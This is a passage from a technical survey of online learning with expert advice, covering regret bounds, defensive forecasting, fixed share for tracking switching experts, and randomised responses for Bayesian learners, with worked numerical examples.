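A learner who must guess 0 or 1 can follow the weighted majority instead. Wu and colleagues analyse a version that multiplies the weight of each wrong expert by 1 − η. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on wrong experts, so the total falls by at least a fraction η/2. For η below one half, the learner therefore makes at most 2(1 + η)L* + (2 ln N)/η mistakes. In the example with 100 mistakes by the best of ten experts, this bound allows 260 mistakes, compared with an expected 123 for the randomised learner. No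 deterministic learner can avoid the factor of 2, because the adversary described earlier can make it wrong at least twice as often as the better constant guess.

### When the number of rounds is unknown

The tuned rate depends on T, which the learner may not know. The standard remedy is the doubling trick, in which the learner restarts the algorithm for runs of one, two, four, eight rounds and so on, tuning η to the length of each run. The bounds for the separate runs add up to at most 3.4 times the bound for a known T, or 366 for ten experts and 10,000 rounds. The same trick works for other unknown quantities. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) suggests it for a measure of how much the learner's and the experts' losses differ.

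Each restart throws away everything the learner has learned. It can avoid this by lowering the rate a little in every round, using η = 2√(ln N / t) in round t. According to Guzmán et al., the regret is then at most √(T ln N) for every T, which is 152 in the example and only √2 times the bound for a known T. As of 2022, nobody knew whether any algorithm could do better than this for a general number of experts, as *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* reports. (That paper's constants are twice as large because its losses span a range twice as wide.)

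### Why the square root cannot be removed in general

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, uses random losses to show that no algorithm can do much better. Suppose a fair coin decides, separately for each expert and each round, whether that expert loses 0 or 1. Over T rounds, any learner loses T/2 on average, and so does any expert chosen in advance. But regret compares the learner with the expert that turned out best, and that expert's expected loss is below T/2 because it is chosen after the losses are known. The expected regret is the gap between these two expected losses, and at least one sequence of losses must give the learner at least that much regret.

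The calculation is easy with two experts. Suppose the outcomes are fair coin flips, and one expert always guesses 1 while the other always guesses 0. The better expert's loss is the smaller of the number of 1s and the number of 0s, which is T/2 minus half the gap between them. The gap is how far a random walk ends from its start after T steps, about √(2T/π) on average. Any learner loses T/2 on average, so its expected regret is half the average gap, about √(T/(2π)), or 40 over 10,000 rounds. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2014) confirms that half the expected distance is exactly the best worst-case regret for two experts, a case Thomas Cover had solved in 1967.

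With N experts, each total loss has a standard deviation of √T/2, and the best of many independent totals is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the mean. Multiplying the two gives √((T ln N)/2), the same expression as the upper bound. This estimate is accurate only for large N. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the best total is about 77 below the mean, while the upper bound is 107. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning with Expert Advice* (2015) gives a version of the lower bound that holds for any finite T and N.

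Optimal algorithms are known for two experts. When T, the number of rounds, is known in advance, Cover's algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to T². *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) gives a fast algorithm with regret at most 1.3 above √(T/(2π)). When T is unknown, Harvey, Liaw and colleagues prove in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (2020) that the best possible regret guarantee holding after every round t is γ√t/2, where γ ≈ 1.31 is a constant from the study of Brownian motion.

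| Algorithm for two experts | Must know T? | Regret after 10,000 rounds, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Fast version of Cover's | Yes | 41 |
| Exponential weights, fixed rate | Yes | 59 |
| Harvey and colleagues | No | 65 |
| Exponential weights, decreasing rate | No | 83 |

The simple method's regret is therefore only slightly higher than that of the optimal methods, and not knowing T raises regret by more than 50% even for the best possible algorithm.

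Some kinds of loss have a harder worst case than coin flips. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) studies losses that are occasionally enormous and obtains a stronger lower bound from a construction in which the best expert always has zero loss and every other expert has a positive loss only rarely. Because even a long run of zeros is weak evidence that an expert is the best, the learner has to wait for the rare positive losses that rule the others out.

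### Losses for which the regret stays small

The coin-flip argument fails when averaging the experts' forecasts is better than choosing one of them. Suppose one expert reports 0, another reports 1, and the learner reports ½. Under absolute loss, |p − y|, the learner loses ½, the average of the experts' losses. Under squared loss, (p − y)², the learner loses ¼, while the experts still lose ½ on average. If fair coin flips determine the outcomes, the learner beats each expert by ¼ per round on average, which far outweighs the better expert's luck.

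This gain can cancel the term η²/8 in the proof. A loss ℓ is α-exp-concave if, for each outcome y, e^(−αℓ(p, y)) is a concave function of the forecast p, one that bends downwards. Let p be the weighted average of the experts' forecasts, and let m now be the loss of p. With η = α, the weighted average of e^(−αℓ) over the experts is then at most e^(−αm). No error term accumulates over the rounds, so the regret is at most (ln N)/α for any T.

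Wu and colleagues show that log loss is 1-exp-concave. With log loss, an expert's weight is the probability it gave to the outcomes so far, so the update is Bayes' rule and the regret bound is ln N, as for an equally weighted mixture. They also show that the Brier loss, which sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, is ¼-exp-concave. With two outcomes, the Brier loss is twice (p − y)², so squared loss is ½-exp-concave and the regret is at most 2 ln N. For ten experts, this bound is 4.6 regardless of the number of rounds. Absolute loss is not exp-concave for any α, because the exponential of a straight line bends upwards.

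A continuous range of comparators usually adds a term that grows as ln T. Suppose a learner competes with the best constant forecast between 0 and 1 under squared loss over T = 10,000 rounds. It can use the 101 constants 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1 as experts. The best constant overall is the average outcome, and a constant that differs from it by δ has a total loss Tδ² higher. Some expert is within 0.005 of the average, so its total loss is at most 0.25 higher. The learner's total regret is therefore at most 2 ln 101 + 0.25 ≈ 9.5. Longer sequences need a finer grid, with a spacing of about 1/√T, and the bound grows as ln T.

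A learner gets this benefit only if it is scored on the number it reports. A learner that must guess 0 or 1 cannot report a number in between, and its regret on coin flips is of order √T however good its forecasts are.

### Defensive forecasting

Defensive forecasting is a different way to obtain similar guarantees. It first specifies which errors should stay small, then derives forecasts that prevent them from growing. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced the method in 2005, and Perdomo and Recht present it in their 2025 tutorial, *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*.

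Their first example asks only that the forecasts add up to roughly the number of 1s. Let S be the sum of y − p over the rounds so far. After one more round, the square of this accumulated error is

(S + y − p)² = S² + 2S(y − p) + (y − p)².

The forecaster does not know y, but it can ensure that the middle term is not positive. If S is positive, it reports 1, so y − p is 0 or −1. Otherwise it reports 0, so y − p is 0 or 1. The square then grows by at most 1 per round, and after T rounds the accumulated error is at most √T.

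This rule always forecasts the previous outcome (starting with 0), and its accumulated error never exceeds 1. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … it forecasts 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which is wrong in every round even though the totals match after every even round. Keeping an error small is therefore useful only if that error measures the performance we care about.

Low regret requires tracking two errors. Suppose the learner makes the choice a(p) that would be best if a 1 really had probability p. For any choice a, let d(a) be its loss if a 1 occurs minus its loss if a 0 occurs. The actual loss of a then differs from its expected loss under the forecast by (y − p)d(a). Let B be the largest possible size of d(a). The learner tracks

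U = the sum of (y − p)d(a(p)) and V = B times the sum of (y − p).

The derivation has four steps.

1. In the next round, U² + V² changes by 2(y − p)S(p) plus at most 2B², where S(p) = U·d(a(p)) + V·B.
2. If S(1) ≥ 0, the learner reports 1. If not, but S(0) ≤ 0, it reports 0. In the remaining case S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so if d(a(p)) changes continuously with p, there is a forecast between them at which S(p) = 0. The learner finds it by repeatedly halving the interval. In every case (y − p)S(p) is at most zero for both outcomes.
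3. After T rounds, U² + V² is therefore at most 2B²T, and neither U nor V exceeds B√(2T) in size.
4. The learner's actual loss is at most |U| above what its forecasts implied. By the definition of a(p), no fixed choice had a lower expected loss under those forecasts. The actual loss of a fixed choice is at most |V| below its expected loss. The regret is therefore at most |U| + |V|, which is at most 2B√(2T).

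For squared loss B is 1, so the regret is at most 283 over 10,000 rounds. This is much weaker than the bound of 9.5 above, but the derivation requires only a limit on d(a) and the continuity in step 2, not the curvature of the loss. The learner's forecasts need not be probabilities of anything. Perdomo and Recht stress that, after the fact, one can treat even outcomes chosen by an adversary as if they had been drawn from the forecasts.

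The continuity condition excludes 0–1 loss. Under that loss, d(a(p)) jumps from 1 to −1 as p passes one half, so S(p) can change sign without being zero. The same jump is why the urn's good forecasts led to bad guesses. Perdomo and Recht handle a jump in another problem, quantile forecasting, by having the forecaster randomise between two nearby forecasts on either side of the jump.

### What the two methods share

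Both proofs track a quantity that measures accumulated regret or error and show that it cannot grow much, whichever outcome occurs. Kasy makes the resemblance explicit by proving a bound for exponential weights in the style of defensive forecasting. He expands a function of the accumulated regrets, shows that the first-order term is never positive, and adds up the second-order terms. His bound, √(2T ln N), is twice the one above.

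For losses such as log loss and squared loss, the two methods are almost the same. In the tutorial's version for experts, the forecaster tracks the sum of e^(λR) over the experts, where R is its regret to each expert so far. This sum equals the sum of the exponential weights with η = λ, multiplied by e^(λM), where M is the forecaster's total loss. It starts at N, the number of experts. If the forecaster can always find a forecast that keeps the sum from growing under either outcome, every regret stays at or below (ln N)/λ. Perdomo and Recht show that it can with λ = 1 for log loss and λ = 2 for squared loss.

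For squared loss the regret is then at most (ln N)/2, a quarter of the bound for the weighted average. We can solve for the forecast directly. Let A₁ be the average of e^(−2(f − 1)²) over the experts' forecasts f, counted by their current weights, and let A₀ be the average of e^(−2f²). The forecast that makes the sum equal under both outcomes is

p = ½ + ¼ ln(A₁/A₀).

If an expert with 80% of the weight reports 1 and another with 20% reports 0, the improved forecast is about 0.75 instead of the weighted average of 0.80. With the 101 constants as experts, using this forecast reduces the regret bound from 9.5 to 2.6.

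In *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*, Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues (2010) compare defensive forecasting with the Aggregating Algorithm, a form of exponential weights that chooses its forecasts more carefully. They find that the two methods give the same guarantees, and even the same forecasts, in the standard setting with finitely many outcomes. *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts* (2014) likewise treats the ordinary weighted average as one possible solution of the inequality that a defensive forecaster must satisfy.

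Defensive forecasting extends more directly to experts whose advice depends on the learner's own forecast, a case that *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (2007) introduced. Such an expert might always report a number slightly below the learner's. A learner using exponential weights cannot average this advice before choosing its forecast, and Chernov and colleagues need a fixed-point theorem to adapt the Aggregating Algorithm. A defensive forecaster already searches for a forecast that satisfies a condition, so it can include the experts' reactions in that search. The reactions must be continuous, which excludes an expert who reports 0 whenever the learner reports at least one half, and 1 otherwise.

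## Competing with strategies that change over time

Exponential weights performs nearly as well as the best fixed expert, but it can be very slow to adapt when a different expert becomes the best. An expert's weight depends on its total loss since round 1, so an expert that did badly early on gets little weight until its total loss is close to the lowest among the experts.

Suppose one forecaster always assigns probability 0.9 to a 1, another always assigns it 0.1, and the outcomes are 5,000 1s followed by 5,000 0s. The learner is the equally weighted mixture of the two, which for log loss is the same as exponential weights. Each 1 multiplies the ratio of the first forecaster's weight to the second's by nine, and each 0 divides it by nine, so the weights become equal again only after all 5,000 0s. For almost the whole second half, the learner assigns the actual outcome a probability close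 to 0.1 and loses about 2.3 nats per round.

The learner's total loss is 12,040 nats. Each forecaster loses the same amount, so the static regret is zero. But a comparator that switches forecasters once, at the right moment, loses only 1,054 nats, so the tracking regret is 10,986 nats. The more experience the learner has, the longer it takes to respond to a change. If the first phase had lasted 1,000 rounds, the recovery would have taken 1,000 rounds.

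### Fixed share

Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced a remedy in 1995, which they called fixed share. It adds one step to exponential weights. With N experts and log loss, each round goes as follows:

1. Forecast with the weighted average of the experts' forecasts.
2. Multiply each expert's weight by the probability it gave to the outcome, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
3. Let each expert keep a fraction 1 − α of its weight and pass the rest to the other experts in equal parts.

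The number α is the switching rate. Step 3 keeps every expert's weight at or above α/(N − 1), however badly the expert has done, provided α is not very large. If an expert starts predicting well after a long bad stretch, its weight therefore grows from a small value instead of an extremely small one.

The table shows what happens after the change in the two-phase example if α = 0.0001.

| 0s since the change | Weight of the forecaster that favours 0 | Learner's probability for another 0 |
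|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.0011 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.108 |
| 3 | 0.084 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.451 | 0.460 |
| 5 | 0.881 | 0.804 |
| 6 | 0.985 | 0.888 |

The learner takes five rounds to change which strategy it favors, instead of 5,000. Over all 10,000 rounds, its tracking regret against the comparator with one switch is at most 10.9 nats, by a bound derived below.

### A hidden Markov model of the best expert

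Steps 2 and 3 are the two steps of the HMM filter, reweighting and moving. *Online Learning of Non-stationary Sequences* (Monteleoni, 2003) derives fixed share as such a filter. The hidden state is the expert that currently predicts best. It stays the same with probability 1 − α and moves to each of the other experts with probability α/(N − 1). The state emits an outcome with the probability that expert gave it. This is slightly more general than an ordinary HMM, because an expert's forecast may depend on all past outcomes.

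Fixed share is therefore a Bayesian mixture with a prior over sequences of experts instead of single experts. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ such sequences, but the filter sums over all of them while storing only ten weights. If α = 0, the prior allows only constant sequences, and fixed share reduces to the ordinary mixture.

In *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, Koolen and de Rooij (2013) describe a family of learners by their priors over expert sequences. In their version of fixed share, when a learner switches, it draws the next expert from all N, including the current one. Under this rule, if α = 1, the weights return to their starting values after every round, so the learner learns nothing.

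The prior describes how the comparator switches, not how the outcomes arise. Koolen and de Rooij (2008) adopt the slogan "we do not understand the data" and call it tenuous to read the prior as a belief about a true sequence of experts, because experts normally predict the outcomes rather than generate them. The learner divides the prior weight among sequences of experts, giving more to those it chooses to compete with more closely.

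In the running example from the first section, fixed share with equal weights on the two forecasters and α = 0.1 makes exactly the same forecasts as the HMM with states A and B. If the outcomes alternate, the HMM is wrong as a theory of the world. The fixed-share guarantee, which is relative to sequences of the two forecasters, still holds because it assumes nothing about the outcomes.

On the alternating sequence, though, the guarantee is weak. A comparator that never switches loses 1.20 nats per round. One that switches every round loses only 0.11, but each switch adds ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats to the bound. The bound is about 1.31 nats per round, and the learner actually loses 1.13. The attack on the running example and the guarantee are both correct, because the guarantee only rules out doing much worse than comparators that switch rarely.

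### The price of k switches

The bound follows from the inequality for mixtures, by which the regret to any member is at most minus the logarithm of its prior weight. Consider a sequence of experts that switches k times in T rounds. The prior picks its first expert with probability 1/N, makes each of the k switches with probability α/(N − 1), and stays put T − 1 − k times with probability 1 − α. Multiplying these and taking logarithms gives

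regret ≤ ln N + k ln(N − 1) + k ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α)).

Let a = k/(T − 1) be the fraction of opportunities at which the comparator switches. The last two terms are smallest when α = a, and they then equal (T − 1)H(a), where H(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) is the entropy of the switching fraction. For any other rate there is a penalty of (T − 1)D(a‖α), where

D(a‖α) = a ln(a/α) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − α)).

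So the full bound is

regret ≤ ln N + k ln(N − 1) + (T − 1)[H(a) + D(a‖α)].

Monteleoni quotes Herbster and Warmuth's result in this form. She describes k as the number of segments, but the formula is correct when k is the number of switches. The derivation requires no assumptions about the source of the outcomes or the quality of the experts. Koolen and de Rooij point out that the experts may even conspire against the learner.

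Each term accounts for one unknown about the comparator: which expert comes first (ln N), which expert each switch leads to (k ln(N − 1)), and when the switches happen (the entropy term). For ten experts, 10,000 rounds and 20 switches, the terms are 2.3, 43.9 and 144.3 nats, a total of 190.5, or 0.019 nats per round. Most of the total comes from the timing of the switches. There are about e¹⁴² ways to place 20 switches among 9,999 opportunities, so the entropy term is only about 2 nats more than the logarithm of that number.

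The penalty for a wrong switching rate is mild for small errors and severe for large ones, especially if the rate is too high.

| Switching rate α | Penalty (nats) | Total bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 28 | 219 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 194 |
| 0.002 (the best) | 0 | 191 |
| 0.004 | 6 | 197 |
| 0.02 | 136 | 326 |
| 0.1 | 953 | 1,144 |

With α = 0.1, the learner assigns probability 0.1 to a switch in every round, which adds about 0.1 nats of extra loss in nearly every round without one. Any fixed α > 0 has a similar effect, so the bound grows linearly in T even against a comparator that never switches.

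### Bounded losses

For losses between 0 and 1, step 2 becomes the exponential-weights update with learning rate η, and the learner draws an expert or averages their advice as before. The proof for exponential weights carries over if we treat every sequence of experts as one expert with its own starting weight. The term (ln N)/η becomes B/η, where B is the log-loss bound just derived, so

regret ≤ B/η + ηT/8, which is √(TB/2) at the best η.

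In the example, B is 190.5, the best η is about 0.39, and the expected regret is at most 976, or nearly 0.1 per round. The bound against a single fixed expert was 107. With squared loss, the learner can avoid the square root by using the improved forecast from the previous section, and its regret is at most B/2 ≈ 95. Koolen and de Rooij note that log-loss bounds transfer in this way to every loss they call mixable, which includes squared loss but not 0–1 or absolute loss.

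The next table shows how the two bounds worsen as the comparator switches more often. It again uses ten experts and 10,000 rounds, with the best α and η for each row.

| Switches | Log-loss regret per round (nats) | Expected regret per round, losses between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.019 | 0.098 |
| 100 | 0.078 | 0.198 |
| 1,000 | 0.545 | 0.522 |

For a fixed number of experts, both bounds are sublinear if and only if k/T goes to zero. With k = √T, for example, the bounded-loss regret grows as T^(3/4) times a logarithmic factor. With k proportional to T, the regret is linear, which no learner can avoid, by the earlier coin-flip argument.

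Over a finite number of rounds, the guarantee stops being useful at a lower switching rate. In binary guessing, tossing a fair coin keeps the expected regret per round at or below one half against any comparator. With ten experts, the fixed-share bound on regret per round exceeds one half when the comparator switches more than about once every 11 rounds.

### Learning the switching rate

The best α depends on the number of switches, which the learner doesn't know in advance. A Bayesian would also put a prior on α, and the resulting learner has a good worst-case bound too.

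The switching method of Paul Volf and Frans Willems uses a Beta(½, ½) prior on α, the same prior as in the Krichevsky–Trofimov forecaster. The learner in effect predicts a second binary sequence, "switch" or "stay", alongside the outcomes. Koolen and de Rooij show that the method's regret relative to fixed share with the best rate is at most ln 2 + ½ ln T, which is 5.3 nats in the example. But the learner has to keep separate weights for every possible number of past switches, so its running time grows as T².

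Monteleoni's algorithm, Learn-α, saves time by running several copies of fixed share with different rates and mixing them by Bayes' rule. She compares each copy with the best copy, instead of with the best sequence of experts, and shows that their losses differ by at most (T − 1)D(α*‖α), where α* is now the rate that would have given fixed share its lowest loss on the actual sequence. This bound vanishes when α = α*, so it can be used to decide how finely to space the candidate rates. (Koolen and de Rooij later found a faulty lemma in the thesis, but they confirmed this theorem and gave another proof.) With m candidates, the extra regret is at most ln m plus the bound for the candidate nearest α*. She concludes that about √T candidates are enough to keep the extra regret to ½ ln T plus a constant.

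The conclusion is right only if the candidates are well placed. Monteleoni spaces them evenly between 0 and 1, which is too coarse near zero, where the useful rates usually are. With 100 evenly spaced candidates, the lowest is 0.0099, and in the example it incurs a penalty of 47 nats. She misses this because she replaces 1/(x(1 − x)) with its smallest value, 4, instead of its largest. We can fix the spacing by writing α as the squared sine of an angle and spacing the angles evenly. With 100 candidates at the midpoints of equal angle intervals, the penalty is at most about 6.2 nats, whatever the best rate is. According to Koolen and de Rooij, the version that Monteleoni published with Tommi Jaakkola uses about √T points, chosen by numerical optimisation.

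An even simpler method is to let the switching rate fall over time, for example by setting it to 1/(t + 1) after round t. The negative log prior probability of never switching over T rounds is then ln T, and each switch after round t adds ln t plus a term for the choice of new expert. Koolen and de Rooij analyse a nearly identical schedule, which needs no knowledge of T or k and takes no more computation than ordinary fixed share.

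| How the learner sets the rate | Log-loss bound in the example (nats) | Running time grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the best rate | 191 | NT |
| Beta(½, ½) prior | 196 | NT² |
| 100 well-placed candidates | 197 | NT√T |
| 1/(t + 1) after round t | 240 | NT |

The last bound assumes that all 20 switches come near the end, where they add the most to the bound. If the switches are evenly spaced, the bound falls to 221.

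Even with this schedule, the regret keeps growing as ln T after the last switch. But we often expect switching to stop, as when the forecasters are statistical models of different complexity. A simple model tends to predict best at first, because it needs few data to estimate its parameters, and a more complex one later becomes permanently better. Koolen and de Rooij handle this case with a switching rate that falls quickly enough for its sum over all rounds to stay finite, so the prior gives positive probability to no further switches. With ten experts and one switch after round 100, their bound is 13.3 nats for any number of rounds, while the 1/(t + 1) schedule gives 18.3 nats after 10,000 rounds and 22.9 after a million.

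Other priors work better for other patterns of switching. If switches come in clusters, the learner can put a prior on the lengths of the stretches between them. If the comparator keeps returning to a few experts out of many, it is wasteful to identify the expert from the full set at every switch, as fixed share does. With 20 switches back and forth between two experts out of 1,000, this adds 138 nats to its regret bound. A method by Olivier Bousquet and Warmuth, in which the learner mixes in its own past weights, has regret of order u ln N + k ln T, where u is the number of different experts the comparator uses. In this example, u ln N is about 14 nats.

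### Experts that learn, and experts that arrive late

An expert can itself be a learner, such as an HMM that updates on the outcomes. The bounds still hold, but if the comparator uses an expert on one stretch of rounds, we must decide whether that expert should have learned from all the earlier data or only from that stretch.

Ordinary fixed share treats the experts as black boxes, and each expert learns from all the past data. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, construct data on which this is a serious handicap. The data consist of ten segments of 100 outcomes each. In each segment, the outcomes start from zero and rise steadily by either 0.1 or 0.3 per round. The experts are two HMMs that model the mean as drifting upwards at one of these rates. An expert that has learned from earlier segments predicts a high mean at the start of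 a new one, when the outcomes have dropped back to zero, so its predictions are badly wrong. The resulting losses are so much larger than those of experts that start afresh that the paper plots them on a logarithmic scale.

Starting a new copy of every expert in every round solves this, but the number of copies then grows with T and the running time with T². A black-box expert gives only one forecast per round, so the learner cannot work out what it would have forecast had it started in a different round. Koolen and van Erven show that copies are unnecessary when the experts are HMMs with finitely many states. A switch in the combined model resets the expert's internal state as well as the choice of expert. The regret bound has the same form as before, and the running time is of the same order.

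Resetting does not always help. If one pattern runs through the whole sequence and the experts differ only in how quickly they learn it, each expert should use all the data.

Shalizi and colleagues keep both possibilities open by adding a new expert every τ rounds. Each new expert trains at first on the most recent τ outcomes and then goes on updating. The first expert has seen everything, and the newest only recent data, so at any time some expert suits a stable world and another suits a world that has just changed. A newcomer receives an equal part of the weight that the experts share in that round. After n rounds there are q = 1 + ⌊n/τ⌋ experts. For losses between 0 and 1, the regret against the best sequence with at most m switches, each to an expert already in the pool, is at most

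√((n/2)[(n − 1)H(a) − ln(1 − a) + m ln q]), with a = m/(n − 1).

The pool grows without limit, but its size enters only through a logarithm, so the bound remains sublinear for fixed m.

Their example is the quarterly growth of US gross domestic product from 1947 to 2010, a series of 252 observations. They add a new expert every 16 quarters and allow 15 switches. The formula then gives a regret of at most 111, or 0.44 per quarter when the largest possible loss is 1. This guarantee is weak, and any good performance on such a short series is due more to the experts than to the theorem. The forecaster must also choose how much weight to give each new expert, which the paper treats as an important open issue.

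### Regret on every interval

Fixed share with the rate 1/(t + 1) also has low interval regret under log loss. Take any interval from round r to round s, with r at least 2, and any expert:

1. Just before round r, the sharing step has given the expert a weight of at least 1/(r(N − 1)).
2. From then until round s, the expert keeps at least a fraction t/(t + 1) of its weight in the sharing step after each round t. These fractions multiply to r/s.
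3. The probability that the learner gives to the outcomes in the interval is therefore at least 1/(s(N − 1)) times the probability the expert gives them.

The regret on the interval is at most ln(s(N − 1)), or ln(sN) if the interval starts in round 1. With ten experts, the learner is never more than 11.5 nats behind any expert on any interval within 10,000 rounds. The ordinary mixture fell 10,986 nats behind on the second half of the two-phase example.

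Koolen and de Rooij, citing work that Koolen contributed to, say that fixed share with suitable time-varying rates is optimal by this standard, meaning that no other algorithm can guarantee lower regret on all intervals. But a bound on every interval does not account for what a learner gains by modelling the pattern of switches. With 20 switches, summing the bounds for the 21 intervals gives a tracking bound of 242 nats, compared with 190.5 for the learner who knows the best rate.

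Bounded losses make the problem harder because the best η depends on the length of the interval. With the same sharing schedule, a learner can set η to 0.43, which suits intervals of 500 rounds and gives an expected regret of at most about 54 on each. Its bound on the full 10,000 rounds is then 563, whereas a lower η would give 240. Log loss avoids this conflict because its bound has no term that accumulates with the length of the interval.

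### Gradual change

The switching bound is useless against a comparator that drifts a little in every round. We instead limit such a comparator's total variation to V, as in the earlier definition of dynamic regret. In round t, the comparator outputs a number cₜ between 0 and 1, and its loss on a binary outcome yₜ is |cₜ − yₜ|.

A very simple learner has low regret here. It starts at ½ and, after each outcome, moves its number a fixed step η towards that outcome, stopping at 0 or 1. This is a case of online gradient descent, and the proof follows the squared distance between the learner's number pₜ and the comparator's:

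1. Because the loss is a straight line in the reported number, a step of size η reduces the squared distance (pₜ − cₜ)² by at least 2η times the regret in that round, minus η².
2. When the comparator moves by some amount, the squared distance rises by at most twice that amount, since both numbers lie between 0 and 1.
3. The squared distance starts at no more than ¼ and never becomes negative. Adding up the rounds gives regret ≤ (¼ + 2V)/(2η) + ηT/2.

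With the best step size, this bound becomes √((¼ + 2V)T). For a comparator that drifts from 0 to 1 over 10,000 rounds, V is 1 and the regret is at most 150, or 0.015 per round, on every outcome sequence. The bound is sublinear whenever V/T goes to zero. It also covers abrupt changes. For 20 switches between 0 and 1, it is 634, somewhat better than the 851 that fixed share guarantees with the two constant guesses as experts. Unlike fixed share, however, this learner can compete only with sequences of numbers, not with arbitrary experts.

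Under log loss, a suitable prior over expert sequences has a similar effect. Koolen and de Rooij arrange the experts in a line, for example by the coin bias each one assumes, and let the probability of a move fall by a factor α with each additional place. The regret against a comparator under this drift prior then depends on the total number of places the comparator moves. Suppose there are 101 experts and the comparator moves 40 places over 10,000 rounds, one place at a time. If the prior begins at the comparator's first expert and α has its best value, the regret is at most 289 nats, compared with 445 for fixed share under the same conditions. Fixed share does better on a single jump of 40 places, which adds about 10 nats under fixed share and about 249 under the drift prior. The learner has to choose which kind of change to prepare for, or mix the two priors.

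Much of the literature measures the variation of the environment rather than that of the comparator. *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) assumes that each action's loss in each round is drawn independently from a distribution whose mean may change over time. V is now the sum over rounds of the largest change in any action's mean, and the comparator takes the action with the lowest mean in every round. It can switch any number of times, because when V is small it usually switches between actions with similar means.

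We can get a bound by restarting exponential weights every n rounds. Within a block, the regret to the best fixed action is at most √(n ln N / 2). A fixed action that was best at some point in the block falls behind the comparator by at most twice the block's drift in each round, which adds up to at most 2nV over all the blocks. Shorter blocks reduce this drift term but increase the total regret to the best fixed actions, because there are more restarts. The bound is smallest when n is of order (T/V)^(2/3), which gives a total regret of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3). With ten actions, 10,000 rounds and V = 1, blocks of about 193 rounds give a bound of roughly 1,160. Wei and colleagues report that no algorithm can improve this rate in general, even when the learner sees the losses of all the actions.

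They find lower rates when the losses are not very noisy. If the total variance of the losses and the number of changes in the distributions are both bounded, a learner who sees all the losses can keep its regret bounded as T grows. If V is bounded instead of the number of changes, the best achievable regret still grows as T^(1/3), so slow drift can be harder to follow than a few abrupt changes. A bandit learner's regret must grow as √T even with one change and no noise, because it can discover that a neglected option has improved only by trying it.

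These bounds apply to regret averaged over the random draws, and they rely on the mean losses changing slowly. To turn the restart bound into one that holds for every outcome sequence, we can treat the actual losses as their own means, but then V has to include every change in the actual losses. For a fair coin, the mean losses never change, but the loss of each constant guess changes by 1 in about half the rounds, so V is about T/2 and the bound is vacuous.

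## Changing a Bayesian learner so that its regret becomes sublinear

The adversary in the running example exploited the learner's fixed parameters, its shortage of states, and its guesses, which flip when the forecast crosses one half. A Bayesian can respond by changing how the learner acts on its forecasts, which prior it uses, when it stops relying on its model, or how much of the past it can use. Until the discussion of growing memory, this section compares the learner only with fixed choices, so low regret does not mean that the learner keeps up with change.

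### Softening the response

The simplest way to soften the response is to guess 1 with probability f, the forecast probability of a 1. The table shows the effect over 10,000 rounds on a learner whose only model is the running example, and on one that mixes that model in equal parts with the fair-coin variant.

| Forecaster | Response | Expected mistakes, alternating outcomes | Expected mistakes, all 1s |
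|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | Likelier outcome | 10,000 | 1 |
| Running example | Guess 1 with probability f | 6,770 | 1,890 |
| Mixture with fair coin | Likelier outcome | 10,000 | 1 |
| Mixture with fair coin | Guess 1 with probability f | 5,000 | 1,890 |
| Best constant guess | – | 5,000 | 0 |

For the mixture, randomising removes the damage on the alternating sequence. A small tilt in a forecast now has only a small effect on the expected loss, so the earlier limit on the total tilt also limits the expected number of mistakes. On any sequence, its expected number of mistakes exceeds T/2 by at most ½ ln(1/w), where w is the coin's prior weight, or about 0.35 when w is one half.

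The running example on its own still does badly because its forecasts keep favouring the wrong guess. Randomising makes a good guesser much worse on the run of 1s.

No other continuous response to these forecasts would give sublinear regret either. The filter soon forgets old outcomes, so its forecast depends almost entirely on recent ones. Suppose the outcomes are independent tosses of a coin that lands 1 either 60% or 40% of the time. Any short run of outcomes recurs with either coin and leads to nearly the same forecast. The learner then responds in nearly the same way, even though the best constant guess is 1 for the first coin and 0 for the second. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to T for at least one of the coins. Softening removes the flip, but the learner must also use the long-run frequencies in its forecasts.

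Even with good forecasts, a learner that guesses each outcome with its forecast probability picks the likelier outcome too rarely. If 70% of the outcomes are 1s and the forecast is 0.7, the learner is wrong 42% of the time, while always guessing 1 is wrong 30% of the time. The learner has to favor the likelier outcome more strongly as evidence accumulates.

*Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Feder, Merhav and Gutman, 1992) gives a rule that makes the learner's regret sublinear by randomizing its guesses when its estimate is close to one half. After t outcomes, the learner estimates the chance of a 1 as (number of 1s + 1)/(t + 2). If the estimate is further than ε from one half, the learner guesses the likelier outcome. Otherwise, its probability of guessing 1 rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the estimate rises from ½ − ε to ½ + ε. With ε = 1/(2√(t + 2)), the expected regret over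 T rounds is at most √(T + 1) + ½ on every sequence, which is about 100 for 10,000 rounds. On the alternating sequence, the expected regret over 10,000 rounds is about 49.

The band must keep narrowing for regret to be sublinear. If ε stays at 0.05 and 52.5% of the outcomes are 1s, the learner ends up guessing 1 only three quarters of the time, so its average loss per round stays 0.0125 higher than that of always guessing 1.

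### Thompson sampling

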